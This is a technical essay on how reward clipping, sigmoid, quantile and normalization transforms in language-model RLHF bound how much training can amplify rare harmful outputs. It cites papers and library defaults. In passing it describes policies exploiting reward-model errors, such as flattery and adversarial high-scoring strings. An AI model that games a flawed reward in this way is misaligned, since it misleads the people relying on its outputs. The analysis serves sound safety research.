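This policy is a quantilizer, which the post *when to use quantilization* defines as an agent that picks a random action from the top q proportion of a base distribution, sorted by explicit expected utility. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper as a safer alternative to an agent that maximizes expected utility. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a maximizer that is told to win money on the stock market and does so regardless of whether it causes a crash.

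Taylor's bound covers any harm function h that is never negative:

E_{π_q}[h(y)] ≤ (1/q)·E_ref[h(y)].

The bound for a quantilizer is the earlier bound on graded harms, with 1/q in place of exp(R/β). It holds no matter how poorly the reward matches what people want. For example, a quantilizer that draws from the top 10% (q = 0.1) causes at most ten times the expected harm of the base distribution.

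Taylor also proved that no policy with the same guarantee gets a higher average reward than the quantilizer. Suppose a developer doesn't know h and wants the bound to hold for every possible h. Since h could be 1 on any single response and 0 elsewhere, the density ratio can't exceed 1/q on any response. To maximize average reward within that limit, a policy multiplies the probabilities of the best-scoring responses by 1/q, starting from the top and stopping when the total reaches 1. This policy is the quantilizer. The clipped optimum at a positive β keeps its density ratio below 1/q. In the normal example at β = 0.1, it puts 77% of its probability on responses at the ceiling.

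The strength of the guarantee depends on the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* justifies relying on that distribution by arguing that teachers may forget to penalize some failures, but should not forget the mistakes they often make themselves. For a language model, the same argument assumes that any failure the reward model overlooks is also rare under the reference policy. If the reference policy often flatters users and the reward model scores flattery highly, a cap of 44 on the multiplier gives no protection against flattery.

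The guarantee is also weak for harms that build up over several responses. Suppose some damage occurs only if the model gives a particular kind of answer on three separate prompts, each with a base rate of 1%. The chance of all three is initially one in a million. If training multiplies each rate by 44, that chance can rise to 8.5%.

Clipping and quantilizing also differ when scores tie. Suppose a grader gives 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise, and the reference policy succeeds once in a thousand tries. The 90th-percentile score is then 0, so clipping rewards above that score makes every reward 0, and the optimal policy is the reference policy. A quantilizer that samples from the top 10% and breaks ties at random would keep all the correct proofs and make them ten times as likely. Clipping at a fixed quantile can therefore remove the whole training signal on problems where successes are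 rare.

### A band that moves with the policy

Fu and colleagues also tested clipping each reward to within one standard deviation of a running mean, so the policy trains on clip(r, μ − s, μ + s). The training code updates the mean μ and the standard deviation s as new scores come in. At any moment the clipped reward has a range of 2s, which keeps a single extreme score from dominating an update.

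But the band moves as the policy improves. In the normal example, the upper limit starts at 1, and 16% of the reference policy's responses reach it, so the cap is 6.3. If training raises the mean score to 3 and the spread stays the same, the limit rises to 4 and the cap to about 32,000. At a mean of 5, the limit is 6 and the cap is about a billion. A response that scores 8 earns 1 at the start, 4 when the mean is 3, and 6 when the mean is 5.

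Because the reward for a given response changes with the policy, training has no fixed objective and so no single optimum that a cap could apply to. If the mean μ and the spread s eventually settle, the band becomes an ordinary two-sided clip with R = 2s, and the usual caps apply to its optimum. But no one can say before training where the band will settle, and the threshold keeps rising as long as the policy keeps finding higher scores. Freezing μ and s at their values under the reference policy would remove the problem.

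### Clip settings in training code

Chen and colleagues trace reward clipping to the Atari agents of Mnih and colleagues (2015), which clipped rewards to between −1 and 1. The threshold was fixed and was meant to steady training across games with very different scoring scales. The agents had no reference policy or KL penalty, so R/β isn't defined for them. The limits applied to the reward at each step, so the total over a long game could still be large.

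For language models, Chen and colleagues clip the reward model's score to between −c and c and then subtract the KL penalty. The order matters because clipping the total instead, with c = 5, could let a response that scored 10 become exp(5/β) times as likely before the penalty began to reduce its reward.

Their PPO runs (proximal policy optimization, the standard algorithm for this kind of training) used c = 2, c = 4 or no clipping, with β between 0.0025 and 0.02, so R/β ranged from 200 to 3,200 in the clipped runs. They used DeepSpeed-Chat, an open package for this training, and note that DeepSpeed's own code also clips rewards. They found that the choice of β made little difference once they clipped. In the normal example, the cap likewise stays between 42 and 44 over their whole range of β, although runs of about 700 steps may stop well short of the optimum.

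Among current open libraries, OpenRLHF clips rewards by default. Its *RL Training Guide* gives a default range of −10 to 10 for raw rewards and an initial KL coefficient of 0.01. With this fixed threshold, R/β is 2,000, and exp(2,000) is about 4×10⁸⁶⁸. The ceiling mass may not help much either. If the scores on a prompt have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, a threshold of 10 is five standard deviations out and the cap is 3.5 million. The guide also has an option to normalize rewards by a running mean and standard deviation. Clipping at ±10 after that step would set moving limits ten standard deviations either side of the mean, which ordinary scores would almost never reach.

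The guide's recipe for mathematics lowers the KL coefficient β to 0.00001. With a grader that gives only 0 or 1, the clip never takes effect, R is 1, and R/β is 100,000. Any protection the optimum has comes from the fraction of problems that the reference policy already solves.

TRL, Hugging Face's training library, doesn't clip rewards by default. Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer* documents an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average of the others in its group. The trainer has an optional clip range for rewards, set to none by default, and its KL coefficient β defaults to 0.05. The library's PPO trainer has the same default coefficient and lists no option for clipping rewards. An older version had an optional score clip, also off by default, according to a user's copy of the configuration file, Hugging Face's *ppo_config.py*. The PPO trainer's "cliprange" setting, 0.2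 by default, clips the ratio between the new policy's probabilities and those of the policy before the latest update. It doesn't change the reward, and therefore doesn't change the optimum.

| Training code | Reward clip | β | R/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, clipped PPO runs | fixed, ±2 or ±4 | 0.0025 to 0.02 | 200 to 3,200 |
| OpenRLHF, defaults | fixed, ±10 | 0.01 | 2,000 |
| OpenRLHF, mathematics recipe with a 0-or-1 grader | fixed, ±10, never reached | 0.00001 | 100,000 |
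| Hugging Face, RLOO defaults | none | 0.05 | no limit from clipping; 20 for a 0-or-1 grader |
| Hugging Face, PPO defaults | none | 0.05 | no limit from clipping |

Even the smallest value among the clipped runs, 200, gives a range bound of 7×10⁸⁶. At these settings, a clip usefully limits harm only on prompts where a fair share of the reference policy's responses reach the threshold. Neither library's clip option adjusts the threshold to make that happen, but both libraries accept a custom reward function that receives the prompt and the response. A developer could compute and store a threshold for each prompt before training, then have the function return the smaller of the score and that threshold.

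## What do log-sigmoid and sigmoid transformations guarantee?

A clip gives every response above the threshold the same reward, so the optimal policy doesn't distinguish a good answer from an excellent one when both are above it. A saturating transformation, which flattens gradually at high scores, keeps the full ranking and shrinks the gaps near the top. The log-sigmoid and sigmoid transformations are both of this kind, and they come from the statistical model behind most reward models. That model also explains why raw scores have no upper limit.

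### Reward scores as log-odds

The Bradley–Terry model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who presented it in 1952, gives each item a positive strength p_i. Item i beats item j with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j). For reward models, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, it is common to write the strength as exp(r_i), where the score r_i can be any real number. The probability that people prefer response y to response y′ is then

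P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. Inverting it shows that the score gap r(y) − r(y′) is the logarithm of the odds that y wins. A gap of 4.6 corresponds to a 99% chance of winning and a gap of 6.9 to 99.9%, and the chance approaches 100% only as the gap grows without bound.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL penalty weakens when people always prefer y to y′. The score gap that fits the data is then infinite, and the optimal policy never produces y′, whatever the value of β. A small dataset can produce this result by chance. If people prefer y 80% of the time, three independent comparisons will all favour y about half the time, and the gap that best fits those three is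 again infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that in practice reward models underfit such data, which keeps the scores finite.

### Why the reward needs centering first

Only differences between scores enter the formula, so training leaves an arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that this constant doesn't change the KL-regularized optimum as long as the policy trains on raw scores.

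Adding a constant to every score can change the optimal policy when the scores pass through a nonlinear function. Suppose two answers to a prompt score 0 and 2. The sigmoid turns these into 0.50 and 0.88, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy raises the better answer's probability relative to the other's by a factor of 45. Adding 6 to both scores leaves the reward model's predicted preferences unchanged, but the transformed rewards become 0.9975 and 0.9997, and the factor falls to 1.02.

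Shifts of this kind are large in real reward models. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) estimated how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. The share ranged from 34% to 64% across six open reward models on HelpSteer2, a set of rated answers, but was close to zero for the human ratings on the same prompts. An uncentered sigmoid would flatten the reward on some of those prompts and not on others because of score differences that the human ratings don't reflect.

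Centering removes the constant by subtracting a reference reward r_ref for the same prompt before transforming. This can hurt when reward models are instead used to select answers across prompts. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski picked the highest-scoring 30% of answers from a pool covering many prompts, subtracting each prompt's average lowered the helpfulness of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Human ratings on that dataset differed between prompts, so centering discarded useful information about which prompts had good answers. This problem doesn't arise for the optimal policy, where only comparisons between answers to the same prompt matter.

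### Deriving the log-sigmoid reward

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from a goal and work back to the reward. Let G be the event that a response is "good". One reasonable goal is a policy that answers as the reference policy does when its answer is good. By Bayes' rule that policy is

π(y | G) ∝ π_ref(y)·P(G | y).

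Raising P(G | y) to the power 1/β gives control over how strongly the policy favours good responses. The optimum of the KL-regularized objective with reward u is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(u(y)/β), so the two policies are the same if

u(y) = log P(G | y).

It remains to say what "good" means. Wang and colleagues count a response as good if it beats a chosen reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model this has probability σ(r(y) − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference response's score, and the reward becomes

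u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r_ref).

At β = 1, one could sample from the optimal policy without any training by drawing responses from the reference policy until a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model prefers one to the reference response. At β = 0.1, a response would have to win ten independent comparisons in a row, and at β = 0.01, a hundred.

Wang and colleagues give an example with β = 1 and two responses, one that beats the reference response 99% of the time and one that beats it 99.9% of the time. Training on raw scores multiplies the second response's probability, relative to the first, by the ratio of their odds, (0.999/0.001)/(0.99/0.01), or about 10. After the transformation, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. If the reference response is already good, people would see little difference between the two, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell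 them apart. The gap between the factors widens at lower β. At β = 0.1, they are about 11 billion for raw scores and 1.09 after the transformation, and at β = 0.01, about 2.5×10¹⁰⁰ and 2.5.

### The cap on harm

σ is always below 1, so u = log σ(r − r_ref) is always below 0, however high the raw score r. The density ratio is therefore at most 1/Z, where Z is the reference policy's average of σ(r − r_ref)^(1/β). This holds even if the raw scores are heavy-tailed.

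By default, Wang and colleagues set r_ref at the 85th percentile of the reference policy's scores on the prompt. Then 15% of responses score at least r_ref, and σ is at least one half for each of them, so

Z ≥ 0.15·2^(−1/β), and π*(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ 2^(1/β)/0.15.

The ceiling-mass cap with δ = log 2 equals 13 at β = 1, about 6,800 at β = 0.1 and 8.5×10³⁰ at β = 0.01. A harm with a one-in-a-million probability before training therefore stays below 0.7% at β = 0.1, but the cap gives no useful limit at β = 0.01.

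The formula is pessimistic when some responses score well above r_ref. If the scores on a prompt follow a standard normal distribution, numerical integration gives the exact figures.

| β | Cap from the formula | Largest density ratio, standard normal scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | 6,800 | 280 |
| 0.01 | 8.5×10³⁰ | 940,000 |

Even the exact figure grows as β falls, whereas clipping at the same percentile would hold the ratio below 1/0.15, or 6.7, at every β. The two rewards are almost the same function, since log σ(r − r_ref) is never more than log 2, about 0.69, below the clipped reward min(r − r_ref, 0). But clipping gives all scores above r_ref the same reward, while the log-sigmoid still gives higher scores slightly higher rewards, and a small β magnifies those differences. At β = 0.01, a one-in-a-million harm that scored far above everything else would make up nearly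 half of the optimal policy's responses.

For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues trained on the transformed reward with β between about 0.02 and 0.14, which gives caps from 4×10¹⁵ down to 930. With raw scores, they used β between about 0.09 and 0.29. They chose smaller values for the transformed reward because it saturates, which left the policy closer to the reference policy at the same β, and they wanted to compare runs with similar KL divergences. A developer who lowers β so that the policy moves as far as it would with raw scores loses part of the protection.

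The figure of 0.15 also depends on estimating the percentile correctly. Wang and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt, trained models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the scores from the prompt, and assumed a normal distribution. If the predicted threshold is one standard deviation too high, only about 2% of responses reach it and the cap is seven times larger. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference responses instead of a percentile, so the cap depends on what fraction of the reference policy's answers score at least as well as a refusal. If 1% do, the cap at β = 0.1 is about 100,000.

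### No limit on suppression

The log-sigmoid has no lower bound. Far below r_ref it is nearly equal to r − r_ref, so a low score counts about as much as it would without the transformation. Suppose a reward model wrongly scores an unusual but correct answer 5 below r_ref. At β = 0.1, with the normal scores above, that answer is about 5×10⁻²⁰ times as likely under the optimal policy as it was before.

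This is useful when the reward model gives low scores to harmful responses, but the reward model may instead give low scores to something protective. Suppose the reference policy includes a necessary safety warning in 99% of its answers to some prompt, and the reward model scores answers with the warning lower. At β = 1, the cap keeps answers without a warning from growing from 1% to more than 13%. At β = 0.1, the cap of 6,800 is too high to constrain them, and the warning can almost disappear. A cap on increases therefore protects a good behaviour only if responses without it start out rare enough, which rules out protecting good behaviours that are themselves rare.

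### Adding several rewards together

Wang and colleagues also use the transformation to combine reward models, in their case one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. A response now counts as good if it beats a reference response on every property. They assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgments on different properties are independent. The probability of being good is then a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

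u(y) = Σ log σ(r_i(y) − r_i,ref).

Every term is negative, so a high score on one property can't make up for a low score on another. In the paper's example, one response beats both references 90% of the time, and another beats them 45% and 99% of the time. Their raw scores add up to the same total, but with transformed rewards and β = 1, the optimal policy favours the first response by a factor of about 1.8. A single reward model can therefore also suppress a harmful response. If one model scores it 3 below the reference, the tilt multiplies its weight by at most 6×10⁻¹⁴ at β = 0.1, whatever the other models' scores.

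For harms that every reward model misses, the guarantee gets weaker. The sum still can't exceed zero, but with n reward models a response that just reaches all n references has u = −n·log 2. If a fraction q_all of the reference policy's responses reach every reference at once, the cap is

2^(n/β)/q_all.

With two models, both references at the 85th percentile, independent scores and β = 0.1, the cap is 47 million, compared with 6,800 for one model. Wang and colleagues used lower references in their reinforcement learning runs with both rewards: the 75th percentile for helpfulness and the median for harmlessness, with β between 0.014 and 0.11. If the scores were independent, q_all would be 12.5% and the caps would run from about 4 million to 2×10⁴³. The real caps are probably higher, because the paper describes the two rewards as anti-correlated under the initial policy, so fewer responses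 reach both references. Averaging the terms instead of adding them would bring the exponent back to 1/β, but a low score from one model alone would then suppress a response less.

### Preference as reward

Fu and colleagues drop the logarithm and train on σ(r − r_ref), the reward model's estimate of the probability that the response beats a reference response. They call this method Preference as Reward (PAR). The reference responses come from the reference policy, and by default they average the reward over ten of them.

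Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had earlier proposed an objective of the same form to avoid infinite log-odds. Its reward is the probability that people prefer y to a random response from some distribution μ. In their example, there are two responses and one always wins. If μ draws each equally often, and a response compared with itself counts as a tie, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25. The optimal policy then multiplies the reference policy's odds of producing the winner by exp(0.5/β), which is about 148 at β = 0.1. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses this objective to separate the influence of μ from that of the reference policy. In PAR, μ is the reference policy.

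Fu and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.005 in their main experiments, which makes PAR's range bound e²⁰⁰. Two independent draws from the reference policy are equally likely to beat each other, so with many reference responses the reference policy's mean reward is one half. The cap based on the mean reward is therefore e¹⁰⁰, or about 3×10⁴³, which is smaller but still far too large to be useful.

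A useful limit requires that the reference policy already produce some responses that score near 1. For illustration, suppose its scores on a prompt are normal with a standard deviation of 2, and r_ref is their mean. About 1.1% of responses then score at least 4.6 above r_ref and so earn at least 0.99. Setting δ = 0.01 caps the density ratio at e²/0.011, or about 700, and numerical integration puts the largest ratio at about 210. Under these assumptions, a harm with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy stays below one in a thousand after training. The range bound gives no useful limit at the same β.

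The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. With a standard deviation of 1, even the best choice of δ gives a cap of 1.1 million. The number of reference responses also matters, because a response averages 0.99 over several references only if it beats the highest-scoring one by a clear margin. With many references that are as spread out as the other responses, the cap in the illustration rises from about 700 to about 11,000. Drawing a single new reference each time gives the same average reward as using many, and hence the same optimum, but with more noise.

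To find the real figure for a training run at β = 0.005, a developer would have to sample at least a thousand responses per prompt from the reference policy, compute their PAR rewards, and count how many are within about 0.01 of 1. Matrenok and colleagues collect similar data for another purpose when they compute the mean and standard deviation of the reference policy's rewards on each prompt. Estimating the fraction near the ceiling from those two numbers requires assuming a shape for the tail, so a direct count is better. If no responses come that close, the developer can try a larger δ, though exp(δ/β) grows quickly with δ.

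Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's preference probabilities tracked the win rates assigned by a separate judge, DeepSeek-V3, up to about 0.8, and that the relationship weakened above that. This is some evidence that the top of the range is the risky part. PAR leaves only 0.2 of reward to gain above 0.8. At β = 0.1, that gain multiplies the probability of a response at the ceiling, relative to one at 0.8, by a factor of 7. At β = 0.005, the factor is e⁴⁰, or 2×10¹⁷.

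When σ is close to 1, PAR and the log-sigmoid reward are nearly interchangeable, because log σ is close to σ − 1. They differ for poor responses. If one response beats the reference 1% of the time and another does so 0.1% of the time, then at β = 1 the log-sigmoid changes their relative probability by a factor of 10, and PAR changes it by a factor of 1.01. PAR therefore also limits how much training can suppress a response, since the response's probability can't fall below exp(−1/β) times its original value. At β = 0.005 that floor is e⁻²⁰⁰, which is too small to matter in practice.

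### Other curves, and the same curves without centering

Fu and colleagues also tried steeper and shifted sigmoids and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1, which runs from −1 to 1. The table compares their caps at β = 0.005 under the same illustrative assumptions, with normally distributed scores with standard deviation 2, a single reference reward at the mean, and δ = 0.01. The last row uses the log-sigmoid with its usual reference at the 85th percentile instead of the mean.

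| Reward, with x = r − r_ref | Range bound | Responses within 0.01 of the ceiling | Approximate cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ(x), as in PAR | e²⁰⁰ | 1.1% | 700 |
| tanh(x) | e⁴⁰⁰ | 9% | 80 |
| σ(3x) | e²⁰⁰ | 22% | 30 |
| σ(3(x − 3)) | e²⁰⁰ | 1.2% | 600 |
| log σ(x), reference at the 85th percentile | none | 0.04% | 20,000 |

Tanh ranks below PAR on the range bound, but it has the lower cap here because it flattens sooner, so more responses end up near its ceiling. A steeper sigmoid lowers the cap further by removing most of the reward differences between good responses. In the limit, the sigmoid becomes a step function that gives a reward of 1 to any response above r_ref and 0 to the rest. The cap is then 2 if half of the responses are above r_ref.

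Without centering, the range bounds stay the same, but the ceiling mass depends on the arbitrary constant in the scores. Suppose the reward is the plain sigmoid σ(r), with β = 0.005, and scores have a standard deviation of 2 on each of two prompts. On a prompt with a mean score of 6, three quarters of responses earn at least 0.99, and the cap is about 10. On a prompt with a mean score of −6, the cap is about 130 million. The uncentered log-sigmoid has the same problem, because it hardly differs from the raw reward on prompts with very low scores. Fu and colleagues also found that centered curves did better than uncentered ones in their experiments. Wang and colleagues found that the log-sigmoid without centering did worse than raw scores. They also found that centering without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the theory predicts, because centering alone doesn't change the optimum.

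## Do rank-based rewards and normalization give a finite limit?

At β = 0.005, the cap for a sigmoid reward was about 700 under one assumption about the spread of scores and over a million under another, because it depended on what fraction of the reference policy's responses came close to the ceiling. A rank-based reward fixes that fraction in advance. It scores a response by its rank among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt, and 1% of those are in the top 1% however the reward model's scores are distributed.

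### The quantile reward

Matrenok and colleagues train on the quantile reward

u(y) = P(r(y′) ≤ r(y)), with y′ drawn from π_ref,

which is the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than y. A response that matches or beats 90% of them earns 0.9. Only the order of the scores matters. An adversarial string that scores 800 earns barely more than the best ordinary answer, and the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores drops out without any centering.

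If no two responses have the same score, the reference policy's quantile rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. The normalizer is then a simple integral:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

The highest reward is 1, so the largest density ratio is

exp(1/β)/Z = 1/(β(1 − exp(−1/β))).

For β of 0.1 or less, this is almost exactly 1/β. At β = 0.005 the cap is 200, whereas the range bound is e²⁰⁰. The cap is so much lower because a fraction δ of the reference policy's responses earn within δ of the maximum. By the ceiling-mass argument, the cap is then at most exp(δ/β)/δ. This bound is smallest at δ = β, where it equals e/β, less than three times the exact value. Ties between scores can only lower the cap, because tied responses all earn the highest quantile in their group, which raises Z.

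In the worst case, the harmful outputs rank above all others. If their base rate is p, their probability under the optimum is (1 − exp(−p/β))/(1 − exp(−1/β)), or about 1 − exp(−p/β) for small β. At β = 0.005, a one-in-a-million harm rises to 2 in 10,000, a one-in-a-thousand harm to 18%, and a 1% harm to 86%. The reward therefore keeps a harm unlikely when its base rate is much lower than β.

Matrenok and colleagues calculate that, at the optimum, only the top 23% of the reference policy's responses gain probability at β = 0.1, the top 5% at β = 0.01 and the top 1% at β = 0.001. For chat, they trained with β from 0.0003 to 0.003, which gives caps from about 3,300 down to 330, and got their best results at 0.0003. For programming, they used β from 0.003 to 0.03, which gives caps from about 330 down to 33. Apertus, which uses the same method, also has a cap of about 33 at its average β.

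The cap also appears in the training loss. The method fits the logarithm of each training response's density ratio to the target u/β − log Z, which never exceeds the logarithm of the cap. Matrenok and colleagues chose quantiles because this target requires knowing Z. For normally distributed raw scores with standard deviation σ, they show that an estimate of log Z from n samples has a standard error of about √((exp(σ²/β²) − 1)/n). With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, a reasonable estimate would take about e¹⁰⁰ samples, or nearly 3×10⁴³, which they round down to the 10⁴⁰ mentioned earlier. An estimated quantile has a standard error of √(u(1−u)/n), which is at most 0.16 with ten samples.

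### Other functions of the quantile

A developer can apply a further function to the quantile before training. One choice is the logarithm, which gives

Z = ∫₀¹ u^(1/β) du = β/(β + 1).

The highest reward is log 1 = 0, so the cap is exactly 1 + 1/β. The range bound gives no finite limit because the reward has no minimum, but the cap is still finite, as with the log-sigmoid. The density ratio at quantile u is (1 + 1/β)·u^(1/β). If N = 1 + 1/β, this ratio is N·u^(N−1), which is the probability density of the highest of N independent draws from a uniform distribution. The optimum is therefore the distribution produced by best-of-N, which samples N answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. At β = 0.005, N is 201. Matrenok and colleagues credit this result to two earlier methods, vBoN and BOND, and report that the logarithm did slightly worse than the plain quantile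 in preliminary experiments.

Another choice rewards each response with the standard normal value at its quantile, so the median response earns 0 and one at the 97.7th percentile earns 2. The normalizer is then exp(1/(2β²)), which is finite and known exactly, and that is all the training method needs. But the rewards are distributed as in the unbounded normal example, so there is no cap. Ranking the responses therefore gives a cap only if the reward for the top rank is finite.

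For small β, the cap depends on how steeply the function f rises at the top. If its slope there, f′(1), is positive and finite, Z is approximately exp(f(1)/β)·β/f′(1), so the cap is about f′(1)/β. Matrenok and colleagues prove that the optimal policies for all such functions converge as β falls, once β is rescaled by the slope. A function that is flat at the top has a lower cap.

| Reward, as a function of the quantile u | Range bound at β = 0.005 | Largest density ratio at β = 0.005 |
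|---|---|---|
| u | e²⁰⁰ | 200 |
| u² | e²⁰⁰ | 400 |
| √u | e²⁰⁰ | 100 |
| 1 − (1−u)² | e²⁰⁰ | 16 |
| min(u, 0.99) | e¹⁹⁸ | 67 |
| log u | none | 201 |
| normal value at u | none | no limit |

The reward min(u, 0.99) clips at a separate threshold for each prompt. Its cap stays below 100 at every β. The lowest figure in the table is 16, but that figure grows like 1/√β as β falls.

### Estimating the quantile from a few samples

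Matrenok and colleagues estimate the quantiles because the exact values are unknown. Before training, they sample n responses to each prompt from the reference policy. The reward of a response is then the share of those n that score no higher than it does. They use one sample per prompt for the chat dataset Magpie-Air, three for UltraFeedback and 20 for programming problems from LeetCode.

Every response that matches or beats all n samples now ties for the top reward of 1. The ceiling mass q is the probability that a response from the reference policy is in this tie, and when β is small compared with 1/n, the cap is close to 1/q. With one sample, q is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The cap is about 2 if the sample has the median score, since half of all responses then tie at the top, but it is very large if the sample is one of the best answers the reference policy can give.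 The table shows the results at β = 0.003, assuming no ties in the scores themselves.

| Samples per prompt | Median cap | Share of prompts with a cap above 333 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 4.8 | 0.9% |
| 20 | 29 | 6% |
| exact quantile | 333 | none |

On most prompts the estimate gives a lower cap than the exact quantile, but on a few prompts the cap is much higher. With one sample, a response that outranks all others has a density ratio of 1/(q + (1−q)·exp(−1/β)). Averaging this over q gives 1/(β(1 − exp(−1/β))), the same as the cap for exact quantiles. A very rare harm at the top of every prompt's ranking would therefore increase as much on average as with exact quantiles, but most of the increase would be on a small share of prompts. Drawing new samples throughout training would even out the cap across prompts, because the average reward of each response would then be its exact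 quantile.

### Ranking against the current policy

As with clipping thresholds, the comparison responses have to come from the reference policy. Many methods instead rank each response within a group sampled from the current policy. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) describes two rewards of this kind for GRPO-style training. One replaces the reward model's score with a normalized rank within the group. The other adds a bounded rank-based correction to a right-or-wrong score.

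A rank is as bounded as a quantile, but the cap on the final policy is very different. Suppose the groups are large and training settles on a policy that is optimal for its own ranking. Let V(u) be the share of that policy's responses that fall at or below the reference quantile u. The slope of V is the density ratio, and the reward is now V itself, so

V′(u) = exp(V(u)/β)/Z.

Multiplying both sides by exp(−V/β) and integrating from u = 0 to u = 1 gives 1/Z = β(1 − exp(−1/β)). The largest density ratio is therefore

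exp(1/β)/Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

This expression was the normalizer when the ranking used the reference policy. The cap rises from 10 to 2,200 at β = 0.1, and from 200 to 4×10⁸⁴ at β = 0.005.

| One-in-a-million harm that outranks everything else | β = 0.1 | β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked against the reference policy | 0.001% | 0.02% |
| Ranked against the current policy | 0.2% | 93% |

When responses are ranked against the reference policy's, one in the top 1% earns at least 0.99, so it can gain at most 0.01 by ranking higher. If they are ranked against the current policy's instead, the same response earns less as training improves the policy. Once most of the policy's responses are in the reference policy's top 1%, a typical one earns about 0.5, and a more extreme one can earn up to 0.5 more.

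### Subtracting a mean and dividing by a spread

Many training pipelines standardize rewards by subtracting a mean μ and dividing by a standard deviation s, which leaves an unbounded reward unbounded. Subtracting the mean leaves the optimum unchanged, as subtracting any constant would. Dividing by s changes the exponent in the tilt from r/β to r/(βs), which is equivalent to training on the raw reward with a penalty coefficient of βs. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2, training on standardized scores at β = 0.1 gives the same optimum as training on raw scores at β = 0.2.

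*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open models, describes a case where the developers had a bounded reward and chose not to use it. They took the reward models' sigmoid outputs, which lie between 0 and 1, and applied the inverse function, the logit, to recover the unbounded scores. They then whitened (standardized) these scores, according to the report, for stability and a proper balance with the KL penalty. The penalty coefficient β was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. If the whitened scores on a prompt followed a standard normal distribution, the bound for light-tailed rewards would restrict only harms with base rates below 10⁻²¹⁷¹ at β = 0.01. Keeping the sigmoid outputs would have capped the reward, though the resulting range bound of e¹⁰⁰ is also too large to help by itself.

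The Llama 2 reward does have an upper limit for harms that its safety model detects. When the safety model scores a response below 0.15, that score replaces the helpfulness score, so the reward before whitening is below logit(0.15), about −1.7, however helpful the response is. This threshold caught 55% of unsafe responses on Meta's safety test set. When an unsafe response scores above 0.15 and the prompt is not tagged as safety-related, the reward is the helpfulness score, which has no upper limit.

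Min-max scaling trains on (r − a)/(b − a), where a and b are the lowest and highest scores so far. This keeps the reward between 0 and 1, but b increases whenever the policy finds a higher score. Suppose the scores so far run from −3 to 3, and the policy then finds a response that scores 8. The new response gets a reward of 1, and the reward for a score of 3 falls from 1 to 0.55. At β = 0.005, the optimal policy for the rescaled reward multiplies the original odds of the new response against one that scores 3 by 3×10³⁹.

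If a and b eventually stop changing, min-max scaling is equivalent to training on the raw reward with a coefficient of β(b − a). The range bound exp(1/β) then holds for scores up to b, but the ceiling mass does not give a useful limit, because b is the most extreme score found in the whole run. If the reference policy's scores are standard normal, only about 5×10⁻¹⁴ of its responses score within 0.05 of the maximum in this example.

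### Standardizing within a group

GRPO standardizes each response's reward using the mean and standard deviation of its own group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives 8 or 16 as the conventional group size. In a group of G responses, no standardized reward can exceed √(G−1), which is 2.65 for G = 8 and 3.87 for G = 16. This is Samuelson's inequality, which *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) states for any list of real numbers. If one reward is d above the mean, the others must be below it by d in total, so their squared deviations add up to at least d²/(G−1). All the squared deviations together add up to G·s², where s is the group's standard deviation. G·s² is therefore at least d²·G/(G−1), so d is at most s·√(G−1).

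A response reaches the limit when all the others in its group have the same score and its own is different. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, show that with a right-or-wrong grader, the standardized reward of a correct response is √((G−k)/k) when k of the G responses in the group are correct. In a group of eight, a single correct answer gets 2.65, while seven correct answers get 0.38 each. A response with a raw score of 800 gets the same 2.65 as one with a raw score of 8 if the other seven score zero.

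Normalizing rewards within a group limits how much one extreme score can affect a single update. The next update samples a new group from the changed policy and computes a new mean and standard deviation. If a response still scores above average, the update raises its probability again. Without a KL penalty, these increases can continue until the policy produces little else.

With a KL penalty, the outcome depends on the group size. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that in very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation is equivalent to using a penalty coefficient of βσ, where σ is the standard deviation of rewards under the current policy. If rewards are normally distributed, exponential tilting doesn't change σ, so it stays constant during training. The final policy is then the one that raw rewards would give with a penalty coefficient of βσ,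 and its density ratio to the reference policy has no upper limit.

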